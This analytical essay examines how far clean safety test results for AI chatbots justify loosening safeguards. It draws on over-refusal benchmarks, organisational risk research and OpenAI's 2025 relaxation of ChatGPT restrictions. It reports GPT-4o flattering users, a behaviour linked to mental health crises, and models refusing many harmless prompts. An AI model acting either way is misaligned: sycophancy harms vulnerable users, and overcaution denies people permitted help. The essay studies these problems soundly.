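If a system passes n independent tests with no failures, the upper 95% confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. A system that fails each test with probability p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of passing all n. The bound is the failure rate at which this chance drops to 5%, which is treated as the largest rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, p ≈ 3/n.

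A system that fails once in every hundred attempts has about a one-in-twenty chance of passing 300 tests in a row, so 300 clean tests are compatible with a failure rate of 1%. The perfect scores that Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 (13B) got on the 100 prompts of SimpleSafetyTests are compatible with failure rates of up to about 3% on prompts of that kind. To rule out a failure rate above one in 10,000 with the same confidence, a company would need around 30,000 clean tests.

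The true rate may be far below the upper bound. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, which explains how drug regulators use the rule, warns that the rule can make side effects nobody has observed look more frequent than they are. Likewise, 300 clean tests don't show that the failure rate is 1%. But a manager who relies on that score to argue for looser rules needs to know how much harm is still possible.

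Published results sometimes omit this uncertainty. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026), an audit of open-weight models (those whose trained weights anyone can download), reports a harmful-response rate of 0.00%, plus or minus 0.00, for Falcon3-7B on one benchmark's toxic prompts. The margin of error should not be zero, because there are only roughly 600 of these prompts and the rule of three puts the upper bound at about 0.5%.

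The tests also have to be independent, and many safety prompts are variations on one another. If 300 tests consist of 30 requests, each worded ten ways, and the system treats all ten wordings alike, the company has effectively run 30 tests, and the bound is nearly 10%. *Absence of Fluoride Varnish–Related Adverse Events in Caries Prevention Trials* deals with the same problem in dentistry. Children in the trials received the varnish more than once, and none had a related adverse event. A child who tolerates one application will probably tolerate the next, so the researchers calculated the bound three ways, assuming that a child's reactions to repeated applications were unrelated, partly related or identical.

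Perfect scores are also a problem for signal detection, because z(100%) is infinite. Researchers usually correct for this by adding half a refusal to the number of refusals and one request to the total. With that correction, a system that refuses 100 out of 100 harmful requests has a z(H) of about 2.58, and one that refuses 300 out of 300 has a z(H) of about 2.94. The second system appears to discriminate better only because its test was longer.

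### Do safer models refuse more harmless requests?

A manager could treat a low harm rate as a rough sign of overcaution if low rates nearly always came from strict thresholds, but two comparisons of many models reached opposite conclusions about whether they do.

In *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models from eight families, including closed models such as GPT-4 and Claude. They had one AI model write harmful prompts and then rewrite them as harmless ones that might still be refused. Three other models voted on whether each rewritten prompt was harmless. This produced 80,000 prompts, including a request for legal ways to hide one's wealth.

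For the main comparison, Cui and colleagues used about 1,000 harmless prompts that at least three of the largest or newest models had refused, along with 600 toxic ones. Models that refused more of the toxic prompts also refused more of the harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Claude 2.1 refused 99.8% of the harmless prompts. The Mistral models refused few of them, but answered about 20% more of the toxic prompts than Claude did.

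Al Hasan and Biswas audited 21 open-weight models and found almost no correlation between the over-refusal rate and the harmful-response rate. The correlation was −0.032, with a p-value of 0.89, so a correlation at least this far from zero would be very common even if the two rates were unrelated. Airavata-7B, an Indian model, wrongly refused 41% of harmless prompts and still gave harmful responses to 12% of toxic ones. Qwen-2.5-7B made each error less than 1% of the time.

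| | Cui and colleagues | Al Hasan and Biswas |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 32, open and closed | 21, all open-weight, some small and regional |
| Harmless prompts | About 1,000 that leading models had refused | Apparently all 80,000 from OR-Bench |
| What counts as safe on a toxic prompt | A refusal | A refusal or a harmless answer |
| Judge | GPT-4 | Llama-3.3-70B, with Qwen-2.5-32B as a check |
| Correlation | 0.89 (rank) | −0.032 (Pearson) |

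A trade-off between safety and helpfulness would produce a positive correlation in Cui and colleagues' study, which compared two refusal rates, but a negative one in Al Hasan and Biswas's, which compared refusals with harmful responses. Al Hasan and Biswas's result of −0.032 is in the direction of a trade-off but far too small to be evidence of one.

Part of the gap comes from one unusually poor model, Airavata. The audit's published rates on OR-Bench reproduce the figure of −0.032, but without Airavata the correlation is about −0.40. Cui and colleagues used a rank correlation, which is less sensitive to extreme values. The rank correlation for all 21 models in the audit is about −0.31. With so few models, neither figure is firm evidence of a trade-off, but they do suggest that the finding of "almost no correlation" depends heavily on Airavata.

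The measured refusal rate also depends on which harmless prompts are used. Llama-2-7B refused 87% of the hard prompts in the 2024 test but about 10% of the much larger set in the audit. Qwen-1.5-7B refused 39% of the first set and less than 1% of the second. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that selecting prompts that leading models had refused exaggerated their results, and that the full set better reflects normal use. Claude 2.1 still refused 73% of the full set. The selection may also have picked up harmful prompts that the voting models had mislabeled as harmless, in which case some of the supposed over-refusals were correct.

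More basically, the two teams counted different things as safety. Cui and colleagues counted refusals of both toxic and harmless prompts, so any general readiness to refuse raises both rates and the correlation between them. In the audit, a model could also succeed on a toxic prompt by answering it harmlessly, for instance by correcting a false premise. This rewards models that avoid harm without refusing, and weakens the link between the two errors.

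Judging harm is also less reliable than recognising a refusal. The two judges' ratings in the audit had a correlation of 0.990 for over-refusal but only 0.356 for harmful responses. On ToxiGen, a set of prompts about demographic groups, one judge rated 0.11% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses as harmful and the other rated 1.12% as harmful. Random errors in either measure make a real relationship look weaker, so a trade-off could exist among these models and still be hard to see.

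The choice of measure seems a likelier explanation than the age of the models. Newer models in the 2024 test generally refused fewer harmless prompts than their predecessors, which could have weakened the correlation over time. But SSP-Bench, which also compared refusals of harmful prompts with refusals of harmless ones, still found a strong correlation in 2026.

### A correlation between models is not a rule for one model

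Signal detection theory can reconcile the two results. If models differed only in their thresholds for refusing, they would all lie on one ROC curve, and the safer ones would always refuse more harmless requests. The safer ones would refuse fewer if the models differed only in how well they distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. When models differ in both ways, the two effects can cancel out.

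The models in the audit differed enormously in discrimination. Treating every harmless reply to a toxic prompt as a hit gives rough values of d′ for four of them:

| Model | Over-refusal rate | Harmful-response rate | Approximate d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% | 3.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% | 4.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% | 5.4 |

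DeepSeek-R1-7B and Llama-3-8B are fairly similar in how well they tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and differ mostly in how readily they refuse. Airavata and Qwen-2.5-7B are at opposite extremes in that ability, and Qwen makes far fewer errors of both kinds. A manager who saw only the harm rates for Llama-3-8B (0.30%) and Qwen-2.5-7B (0.16%) would think both were excellent, but only Llama-3-8B has many wrongful refusals to fix.

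Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that the two errors "do not trade off in any predictable way". That is a defensible description of how models differ from each other, but a company that loosens a product is changing a single model. When Cui and colleagues added an instruction to be helpful and safe, all four models they tried refused more toxic prompts and more harmless ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo refused about 35% more of the toxic prompts and 55% more of the harmless ones. If those are percentage points, its d′, a measure of how well it distinguishes toxic prompts from harmless ones, stayed at about 1.4, and the instruction mostly just made the model stricter.

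OpenAI's releases illustrate both kinds of change. GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 57% of hard harmless prompts in an early 2023 version and 13% in an early 2024 version. But the later version refused only 62% of toxic prompts, and Cui and colleagues think the reduction in wrongful refusals made the model less safe. GPT-4 Turbo also refused 13% of the hard harmless prompts, and the GPT-4 models were much safer than the later GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI had reduced harm without increasing wrongful refusals, which it could not have done by adjusting the threshold alone.

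### When a good score does support loosening

A good safety score can justify checking for overcaution. Among the models that Cui and colleagues tested in 2024, those that did best on toxic prompts usually refused many harmless ones. A manager who suspected the same of a similar product would probably be right, but would need further evidence before acting on the suspicion.

The test has to resemble the misuse the product will face and cover the product as users get it, with its filters and standing instructions in place. It also has to be large enough that the upper bound on the failure rate is tolerable. If a company can accept at most one harmful response per 100 harmful requests, 300 independent tests with no harmful responses only just meet that standard and leave no margin for loosening the safeguards.

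Someone must then measure how often the system refuses harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, or review a sample of what it blocked. They should break the results down by subject, because strictness can vary a lot within one model. Claude 3 Opus refused 96% of the hard harmless prompts about violence but only 39% of those about sex. A company that found such a pattern would have a much stronger case for relaxing the model on violence than on sex.

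The company must then weigh the harm of wrongful refusals against the harm of wrongful answers, which no test can do for it. If a system wrongly refuses to write swear words in fiction, wrongly allowing them does little harm, so even an imprecise filter may be worth loosening. If the subject is making a nerve agent, one extra harmful response could outweigh the harm of refusing legitimate questions from any realistic number of chemistry students. The company should also check whether it could reduce wrongful refusals by better distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, as Anthropic did when it retrained its biology filter.

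Finally, the company has to test the looser version before releasing it, because the good score applied only to the system at its old threshold. In the worked example, the blunter system's 2% rate was accurate when measured, but the rate was 8.7% after the change.

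## How organisations come to treat safety success as spare caution

A low harm rate cannot show that a system is overcautious, yet capable managers sometimes read it that way. Research on factories, space missions and large websites helps explain why. None of it covered AI safety teams, so applying it to chatbot or moderation teams is an inference, but a reasonable one because the work is organised similarly. Some staff answer for failures, others answer for growth, and executives who see little of either group's daily work choose between them.

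### Prevented harm leaves no trace

In *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, Repenning and Sterman (2001) asked why companies so often abandon improvement programmes that work. They drew on more than a dozen case studies in industries such as semiconductors, chemicals and oil. The title comes from a remark by an engineer at a car company.

The engineer's complaint was that people who prevent defects get less notice than people who rescue failing projects. When nothing goes wrong, the project looks easy. Most of the organisations that Repenning and Sterman studied rewarded the rescuers, and one project leader said this was how he had risen. Over time such people fill the senior ranks and promote others like themselves, so the executives who judge preventive work may have done little of it.

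Chatbot safety has a worse version of this problem. When a chatbot refuses to explain how to poison someone, the log records the refusal but not whether the user would have hurt anybody. Correct and wrongful refusals both appear in the product team's data as users who didn't get an answer. Users who were wrongly refused complain, but the team receives no reports of the harm that correct refusals prevented.

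Factories can sometimes measure the value of prevention because machines break often enough to count. BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, had more than 640 pump failures in 1991 and 131 in 1998, after its staff took up preventive maintenance. At Du Pont, plants that adopted a similar programme cut their direct maintenance costs by an average of 20%, while costs at 23 comparable plants without it rose by 7%. Comparing the number of nerve-agent attacks before and after introducing a filter that blocks questions about nerve agents would provide almost no evidence of the filter's value, because the number in a given year is likely to be zero with or without it.

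These case studies, based largely on interviews, can show how prevention goes unrewarded but not how often, so "most organisations" is the researchers' judgement about the companies they visited.

### A run of successes feels like proof

*Challenger: Fine-Tuning the Odds Until Something Breaks* (Starbuck and Milliken, 1988) describes how success can lead managers to discount warnings. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, because hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber seals were supposed to close. NASA had found eroded seals after several earlier flights. The design did not allow for any erosion, so each eroded seal was a warning, but the shuttles had come back safely and managers took their safe return as evidence that some erosion was acceptable.

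Starbuck and Milliken argued that managers tend to credit success to their own skill and procedures and to underestimate luck. As successes accumulate, safety margins start to look like waste and people trim them a little at a time, a process Starbuck and Milliken called "fine-tuning the odds". Each cut has a sensible rationale and most do no damage, so the organisation finds out where the limit was only when something breaks.

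NASA declared the shuttle "fully operational" after only four launches, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Going Back to Space Is Still a Roll of the Dice*. The presidential commission on the Challenger accident found that the agency then cut its safety and quality assurance work, partly because people thought routine flights would need less of it.

Four successes are very weak evidence. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, they are compatible with a failure rate as high as 53%. Even the 24 successful flights before Challenger's last one are compatible with a rate of up to 12%. (These figures come from the full equation because the shortcut, 3/n, is inaccurate for so few trials.) The Los Angeles Times article reported that the shuttle had 1,232 parts whose failure could end a mission. If each had a one-in-100,000 chance of failing, the risk per flight would be about 1.2%. The fleet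 eventually lost two of its 135 missions, or 1.5%. At that rate, NASA had about a 70% chance of getting 24 good flights in a row, so the unbroken record was to be expected even from a dangerous vehicle.

### The near-miss experiments

The shuttle disaster alone cannot show that past success caused the later risk-taking, though the story is persuasive in hindsight. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) tested the idea with experiments, defining a near-miss as an event in which chance helped to avert a failure.

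In their first study, students, NASA employees and NASA contractors read about a project manager on a space mission and rated his performance. In one version of the story his decisions ended in success, in another they ended in failure, and in a third the mission survived by luck. Participants, including those who worked in the field, tended to rate the lucky manager as they would a successful one.

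In a second experiment, students made decisions themselves instead of judging someone else's. They operated a simulated Mars rover, entering its activities day by day, and could look up estimates of how likely its wheels were to suffer damage. They knew that their payoffs depended on the exercise. The researchers gave everyone the same data on failures but showed one group an extra paragraph about earlier near-misses. That group made riskier choices than the others.

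Dillon and Tinsley explain this by separating calculated risk from felt risk. Participants could work out the odds from the failure data, but a story in which things had turned out fine made the same odds feel less threatening. An executive might react to a red-team report in the same way, influenced less by its numbers than by the impression that "nothing happened".

A clean record is evidence of safety, so people should feel somewhat safer after one. Suppose a manager thinks a system is equally likely to fail under 1% or 10% of serious attacks. Her best estimate of the failure rate is 5.5%. After ten attacks with no failures, that estimate should fall to about 3.5%. But she still shouldn't treat the system as safe, because there is more than a one-in-four chance that its failure rate is 10%. If the attackers came within a step of success several times, she should raise her estimate again.

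*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people took more risks when they saw a near-miss as a disaster that did not occur, and more precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. The pattern held for decisions about household evacuation before a hurricane, Caribbean cruises in hurricane season and deep-water oil drilling, and among people with different levels of expertise.

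When Trajectory Labs attacked Claude Fable 5.1, the testers never got a working exploit from the model alone, but they sometimes got one with a second model's help. These results sound reassuring if a summary mentions only the first, and worrying if it leads with the second. Safety teams that want credit for a good result have a reason to write the reassuring summary, which then gives managers grounds to loosen the safeguards.

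### Pressure towards the safety boundary

In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen offered a reason why people who feel safe change what they do, though they don't always. He pictured an organisation's daily work as a point moving inside a space with three edges. Crossing the first means bankruptcy, crossing the second means more work than the staff can manage, and crossing the third means an accident.

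Managers push the point away from bankruptcy by demanding efficiency, and staff push it away from overload by finding easier ways to do their jobs. Both pressures tend to move the point towards the accident boundary. Safety rules and campaigns push it back, but they have to keep doing so because the other pressures are constant.

The three edges also differ in how easy they are to see. A company gets financial results every quarter, and staff know when they are tired, but the accident boundary usually becomes visible only when someone crosses it. Layers of protection make that boundary even harder to see. If one layer weakens, the others catch the problem, so nobody learns that the layer has weakened. In Rasmussen's account, the disasters at Bhopal and Chernobyl followed this kind of gradual migration under cost pressure and were not just coincidences of unrelated errors.

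His model of accidents is hard to test. After a disaster an investigator can nearly always find some drift that came before it, and nobody investigates the companies that drifted and were fine. The model implies that the pressure to loosen precautions exists with or without a good score, and that the score removes a reason to resist it. That would fit Meta, which wanted more engaging chatbots and faced competition from start-ups regardless of what happened at DEF CON.

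The chemical industry shows how slowly the damage can appear. Repenning and Sterman write that when the 1973 oil crisis forced plants to save money, maintenance managers still had to repair whatever broke, so they cut preventive work and training. For a while this looked like a success, because costs fell and machines that weren't stopped for servicing produced more. Then breakdowns increased, mechanics had to abandon planned maintenance to deal with them, and still more machines broke. By 1991 Du Pont was spending 10–30% more on maintenance, relative to the value of its plants, than the industry leaders, and its plants were running 10–15% less of the time.

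### Why loosening seems to confirm the suspicion

The delay also leads managers to the wrong conclusion. In an example from the same article, managers believe that their staff are slacking and want six more hours of productive work per person each week. Under pressure, workers find two of those hours by cutting breaks and web-surfing, and the other four by skipping training and process improvement without the managers noticing. The managers conclude that the workers had been wasting all six hours, three times the true figure. Repenning and Sterman call this a self-confirming attribution error, in which the managers' action produces apparent proof that they were right.

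A manager who suspects overcaution could mistake a rise in usage for confirmation of it. Suppose a company relaxes its chatbot's filter and the number of answered requests rises by 6%. Two percentage points come from harmless requests that the filter had wrongly refused, and four come from requests it had been right to stop. A usage chart doesn't separate the two, so the manager will be tempted to count the whole rise as demand that the safety team had been suppressing. A 13-year-old's romantic role-play adds to engagement figures in the same way as an adult's. The company learns of any harm later, if at all, and by then the manager may have used the apparent success to justify loosening the filter further.

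Repenning and Sterman stress that even talented and dedicated managers fall into this pattern, because the benefits of the shortcut are immediate and easy to trace, while the harm is spread out and seems to have other causes.

### Error budgets

Some organisations deliberately treat good performance as permission to take more risk. Google does this with the reliability of its websites. It explains the method in detail in *Embracing Risk*, a chapter of its handbook for site reliability engineers, the staff who keep its services running.

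The method begins with a target for availability, such as 99.9%. A 30-day month has 43,200 minutes, so a service that meets this target exactly is down for 43.2 minutes, the figure that Google's *Availability Table* gives. Those minutes are the error budget. If the service has been down for only ten minutes, 33.2 remain, and the product team may use them to release new features that could cause an outage. If the budget runs out, releases stop while engineers make the service more robust. (Google more often counts failed requests than minutes, and usually sets the budget for a quarter, but the principle is the same.)

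Google wants its services to beat their reliability targets, "but not by much", and says it treats each target as both a minimum and a maximum. A small improvement in reliability can cost a hundred times as much as the previous one, and users may not notice it, because their phones and networks fail far more often than Google's services do. By this standard, a team that almost never has an outage is too cautious, because it could have released more features.

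The budget also settles a conflict between product developers and reliability engineers. In an early account of the system, published by USENIX (2015), an association for computing professionals, Google staff wrote that most Google outages result from deploying a change. Developers earn good reviews by releasing changes quickly, and reliability engineers by preventing outages, so each group has a reason to resist the other. When both have agreed to a budget, developers who use it up on careless releases can't make more, so they start asking for more testing themselves.

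A safety manager can easily borrow this reasoning, even though it depends on features of outages that many harms lack. If a company tolerates a harmful-response rate of 1% and its chatbot scores 0.2%, the remaining 0.8 percentage points look like an unused budget.

Outages are quick to detect. In one of Google's examples, a service that receives 2.5 million requests a day can fail 250 of them and still meet its target of 99.99%. If a bad release doubles that to 500, monitoring software can show the increase on the same day, and engineers can often restore the previous version. An increase in harmful chatbot answers is harder to detect. Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful answer in one conversation out of every 10,000, and a looser filter doubles this rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the company would have to review about 235,000 conversations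 from before the change and as many from after it. Identifying a failed web request takes no judgement, but reviewers would have to agree on which answers are harmful, which was a problem even for the two AI judges in Al Hasan and Biswas's audit.

Outages are also mostly reversible. A user who can't open a website can try again an hour later, and the next quarter starts with a fresh error budget. But if a chatbot gives someone a working exploit or encourages self-harm, restoring the old filter does not take the answer back. The user may act on it months later, and the company may never learn that its product was involved.

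Finally, it makes sense to add up minutes of downtime because one is roughly as bad as another. Harmful answers range from a rude joke to instructions for a weapon, but a single rate counts them all equally. The 0.8 points of "unspent" harm might be all mild insults, or might include instructions for a weapon.

Google recognises some of these limits. Its handbook compares two failures in an app that stores contacts. If profile pictures sometimes fail to load, engineers should fix the problem promptly. If the app shows one user's private contacts to another, they may be right to shut down the whole service until they fix it, because losing users' trust does more harm than the downtime. In 2024 two Google engineers went further in an article for USENIX. They wrote that error budgets had worked well for simple web services, but that Google's products now had "losses that must never occur", such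 as privacy breaches and data loss, and that the budget for these was zero.

The only sure way for a chatbot to produce no harmful answers is to answer nothing, so a company cannot set an error budget of zero for every kind of harm. Swearing in fiction could reasonably have a budget, because mistakes do little harm and users will report them, but help with biological weapons could not. Between those extremes the company has to choose a number, and the choice may be less scientific than it looks. In a set of slides, Google (2015) advised teams starting out with error budgets to pick a "reasonable but arbitrary metric and threshold". This is good advice for downtime, since a poor choice means a few minutes of outage and the team can correct it. But if a company chose a limit of 1% because it was a round number, a score of 0.2% does not show that five times as many harmful answers would be acceptable.

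Managers who treat a good harm score as a budget also tend to copy the part of Google's system that loosens limits but not the part that tightens them. According to the handbook, the system works only if reliability engineers have the authority to stop launches. At Meta, by contrast, safety staff could only lobby for narrower limits after the company had decided to allow romantic role-play. Without rules set in advance for when to tighten safeguards, a good score can only lead to looser ones.

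### An outage caused by apparently spare capacity

The same USENIX article describes a 2021 accident at Google that closely resembles the misreading of a safety score, although it involved no manager's opinion. Google gives each internal program a quota of computing resources. Another program checks how much of its quota each one uses and automatically reduces any quota that seems too large.

That year the checking program received figures that greatly understated how much a critical service was using. Working as designed, the program calculated a much smaller quota. Google had built in a delay of several weeks so that someone could object before a reduction took effect, but the system never notified anyone that one was pending. When the delay ended, the quota fell below what the service needed, causing a significant outage.

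Google's engineers had paid much more attention to how the program adjusted quotas than to the measurements it relied on. A company can make the same mistake with safeguards if it debates at length how far to relax a filter but never asks whether the test behind the decision was too easy. Google discovered its error because the service stopped working, whereas a safeguard that has become too weak can keep failing without triggering an alarm.

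### Why a team might hide its success

If a team loses staff or authority because of its good results, it has a reason to produce, or at least report, fewer of them. Economists call this the ratchet effect. It was a familiar problem in Soviet planning, where a factory that beat its target one year could expect a higher target the next, and so had a reason to hold back.

Martin Weitzman (1980) worked out the size of the incentive in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*. Suppose a factory earns a bonus of b for each unit it makes above its target, and planners raise the next target by a fraction λ of any excess. One extra unit earns b now. It also raises next year's target by λ, and later targets by smaller and smaller amounts, which reduces future bonuses. If the factory discounts the future at a rate of r per year, those losses are worth b × λ/(r + λ) today. What remains of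 the bonus is:

b × r/(r + λ)

With a discount rate of 10% and a planner who raises the target by half of any excess, the factory keeps only about 17% of the bonus. If the planner never adjusted the target, the factory would keep all of it. The more planners raise targets after good performance, the less reason the factory has to perform well.

For a safety team, the equivalent of a higher target is a smaller budget, fewer people or less say over the next launch. A team that expects to lose half its staff after an excellent quarter might therefore prefer a merely good one. It could achieve this without lying, by choosing harder test prompts, leading its report with the worst examples, or still listing a nearly solved problem as open. This is an inference from economic theory, not an established finding about AI safety or moderation teams, many of whose members presumably care more about preventing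 harm than about the size of their department.

Manufacturing offers closer evidence that a programme can lose resources because it succeeds. In many of the companies that Repenning and Sterman studied, early gains were followed by job cuts or higher performance goals, which took effort away from the improvement work that had produced the gains. A member of the team behind Du Pont's maintenance programme predicted that once problems became rare, the company would move people off the work and the problems would return. Du Pont did later downsize, which limited the programme, but the cuts were part of a company-wide cost-saving drive and may have had nothing to do with the team's success. Analog Devices, an American electronics manufacturer, is a clearer example of the effect on staff. Its quality programme achieved large improvements in less than three years. Then profits fell, the company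 laid people off, and employees' commitment to the programme collapsed.

Yet Repenning and Sterman observed the opposite kind of misreporting, in which engineers hid their problems because managers punished people who had them. At one company, engineers called the weekly progress meeting the "liars' club" because everyone overstated the progress of their part of the project and hoped that someone else's defects would be discovered first. A safety team under similar pressure would make its results look better than they were.

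How a team slants its reports probably depends on what it fears most. It has a reason to use easy tests if its managers blame it for every bad result, and hard tests if it expects to lose staff after a good one. Either choice makes the score less informative. Hard tests may incidentally do some good because they find more faults, but executives who suspect the team of exaggerating risks may start to ignore its warnings, including the accurate ones.

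### When moving people off a solved problem makes sense

A company that never acted on good news would be badly run. Staff who guard against a problem that has gone away could be working on a current one, and a safety team that can never shrink or change its priorities will miss new dangers. Extra protection can also cost more than it is worth. Google gives the example of a service that earns $1 million and could raise its availability from 99.9% to 99.99%. The improvement is worth $900, so the company should not spend more than that on it.

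The argument works only if the manager knows that the problem is solved and not just held in check. Health authorities could stop routine smallpox vaccination because the disease had been eradicated. Measles can become rare in a country, but it returns when vaccination falls. A manager who sees only the number of cases cannot tell these situations apart.

Du Pont's pumps show the same difference within one factory. A more durable seal makes a pump fail less often, so mechanics can safely service it at longer intervals. If the pump runs well only because mechanics service it every month, longer intervals will bring the failures back. For a chatbot, a model that is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones is like the better seal, and a team that updates the filter whenever users find a new way round it is like the monthly service. Most products rely on some of both. Even the better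 model is a less permanent fix than the seal, because users look for ways to defeat it and the company will replace it within months.

Before reassigning people, a manager needs to know which parts of the good result would last without them, and how the company would find out if that judgment was wrong. She should be much more willing to experiment where problems return slowly and visibly, as with spam, than where the first sign of trouble might be a death. Outsiders can find it hard to judge whether a company met this standard, as the dispute over Facebook's break-up of its civic integrity team after the 2020 US election shows.

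She also needs to know how long it would take to reverse the decision. Engineers can often restore a filter's old settings within a day, but replacing a team takes longer. According to Repenning and Sterman, raising a machine's output takes a few months, while improving a more complex process such as product development can take several years. Safety work on a large AI product is probably closer to product development, so a company that breaks up a team after one good quarter could lack that team's expertise for several generations of models.

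## ChatGPT and driving systems: safety gains as a reason to relax restrictions

In late 2025, the heads of OpenAI and Tesla publicly linked safety results to looser rules, a link that was hard to establish at Meta. Sam Altman said that OpenAI could relax ChatGPT's restrictions because it had dealt with serious mental health problems. Elon Musk tied permission to text at the wheel to Tesla's safety statistics. It is less clear whether the improvements justified the changes, or how much either company changed.

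### Why OpenAI had made ChatGPT stricter

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that in April 2025 the company had many candidate updates to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. In a trial, users preferred one of these and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that this version flattered people and was too eager to keep them talking. OpenAI released it anyway on 25 April, but decided two days later to withdraw it when users complained about the flattery.

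OpenAI's safety tests had missed the problem because none measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022. The version OpenAI went back to was also sycophantic and remained the default.

The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. OpenAI had been searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for signs of distress, so it did not see how often users showed them.

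OpenAI then became more careful. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default model in August, validated users less and pushed back against delusions. On 3 October the company updated GPT-5 again to recognise distress better. It also began sending some sensitive conversations to safer models and reminding people to take breaks during long sessions.

### Altman's announcement

On 14 October, eleven days after that update, Altman posted on X that OpenAI had "been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could now "safely relax the restrictions in most cases". According to Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users*, he promised that ChatGPT would act like a friend if the user wanted. From around December, it would also produce erotica for adults who had verified their age, under a principle to "treat adult users like adults".

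In the post, Altman argued that OpenAI had fixed the problem the restrictions were meant to contain, and that the restrictions had made ChatGPT "less useful/enjoyable to many users who had no mental health problems". Only the second argument resembles a charge of overcaution, and he softened it by saying that the seriousness of the issue had warranted the care. The passages Axios quotes contain no figures for either argument.

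The first argument is a good one if the fix and the restriction are separate. A hospital can lift a ban on visitors once an outbreak is over, provided the ban wasn't the only thing keeping the infection out. At OpenAI the two overlapped, because GPT-5's less flattering manner was part of what made it safer and also part of what users disliked. By making ChatGPT more like a friend again, OpenAI risked undoing some of the safety improvement that Altman had cited to justify the change.

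### The figures OpenAI published

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) followed on 27 October. It reported the share of users who showed signs of trouble in a given week and compared the October model with the 15 August version of GPT-5. A poor reply here is one that did not fully comply with the company's guidelines for such conversations.

| Signs in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Fall in poor replies in real use | Good replies in hard tests, August | Good replies in hard tests, October |
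|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 65% | 27% | 92% |
| Explicit suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 65% | 77% | 91% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | About 80% | 50% | 97% |

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so these percentages come to roughly 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million with signs of suicidal planning. Some people appear in more than one row.

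The replies probably did improve. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses and found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones from the new model than from GPT-4o, though any two experts agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. In outside evaluations, Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report. A laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) also found that GPT-5 handled simulated crises significantly better but still responded badly to people who felt addicted to chatbots.

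"Mitigated" is harder to assess, because after a 65% fall, 35% of the poor replies remain, and OpenAI did not say how common they were to begin with. The hard tests don't show that rate, since OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to go wrong. If one in a hundred users with signs of suicidal planning got a poor reply, that would be 12,000 people a week.

### The trend that Adler asked for

Steven Adler led product safety at OpenAI when it banned erotic uses of its models in 2021. In a New York Times essay, which DT Next reprinted in reworded form as *Moral hazard*, he argued that Altman had offered little evidence that the risks were gone. He welcomed the new statistics on suicidal thoughts and psychosis as a small step, but objected that OpenAI had published them "without comparison to rates from the past few months" (quoted in Deepfake Watch).

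His objection holds for the data on users but not for the data on ChatGPT's replies, which OpenAI did compare over time. OpenAI published the share of users in distress for only one point in time, which can't show whether fewer people were having crises than in the spring. This matters because the worst reported cases involved people who grew worse over weeks of conversation, and a model can give better individual replies while just as many users become dependent on it.

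A trend would have been useful but hard to interpret. OpenAI warned that these conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can greatly change the result, and that catching most of the real cases means accepting some false alarms. Suppose that 0.04% of users actually show signs of psychosis or mania and the detector wrongly flags another 0.03%. If the real rate halves, the published figure falls only from 0.07% to 0.05%. The figure could also rise because more people in distress turn to ChatGPT for help, even if it responds to them well.

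OpenAI could have avoided some of these problems, because it already gives different versions of ChatGPT to different groups of users and compares the results. It could assign users at random, keep them on the same version for several weeks and then compare how many in each group showed signs of distress. It would learn more from this than from a trend across its whole user base, but the groups would have to be very large because the signs are rare. Altman's announcement came too soon after the October update for a comparison this long.

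### Could ChatGPT tell who was at risk?

Altman wanted to relax restrictions for users who had no mental health problems, so ChatGPT had to distinguish them from the minority who needed careful handling. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) cannot show that it could do this, because its content tests check only for output that breaks policy and it gives no over-refusal rate.

The addendum's only check on ordinary usefulness is a set of about 4,000 factual questions, of which the October version answered 44% correctly and the August version 46%. This check doesn't measure whether the October version lectured healthy people on their mental health.

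Some outside evidence suggests that GPT-5 is better at telling users apart. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford laboratory, told the Times that it gave advice suited to a particular condition, such as depression or an eating disorder, where a cruder system would only recommend a crisis line. But she also said it could not detect harmful patterns over a long conversation. OpenAI replied that it had made meaningful improvements there, and it reported more than 95% reliability in a new set of difficult long conversations.

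In May 2026 OpenAI described a further update that uses "safety summaries" to help ChatGPT recognise risks that emerge only over time. This time the company also checked harmless conversations, and found that users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without the summaries. Such evidence would have supported Altman's argument, but OpenAI reported it seven months after he made it.

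### A safer model that users found cold

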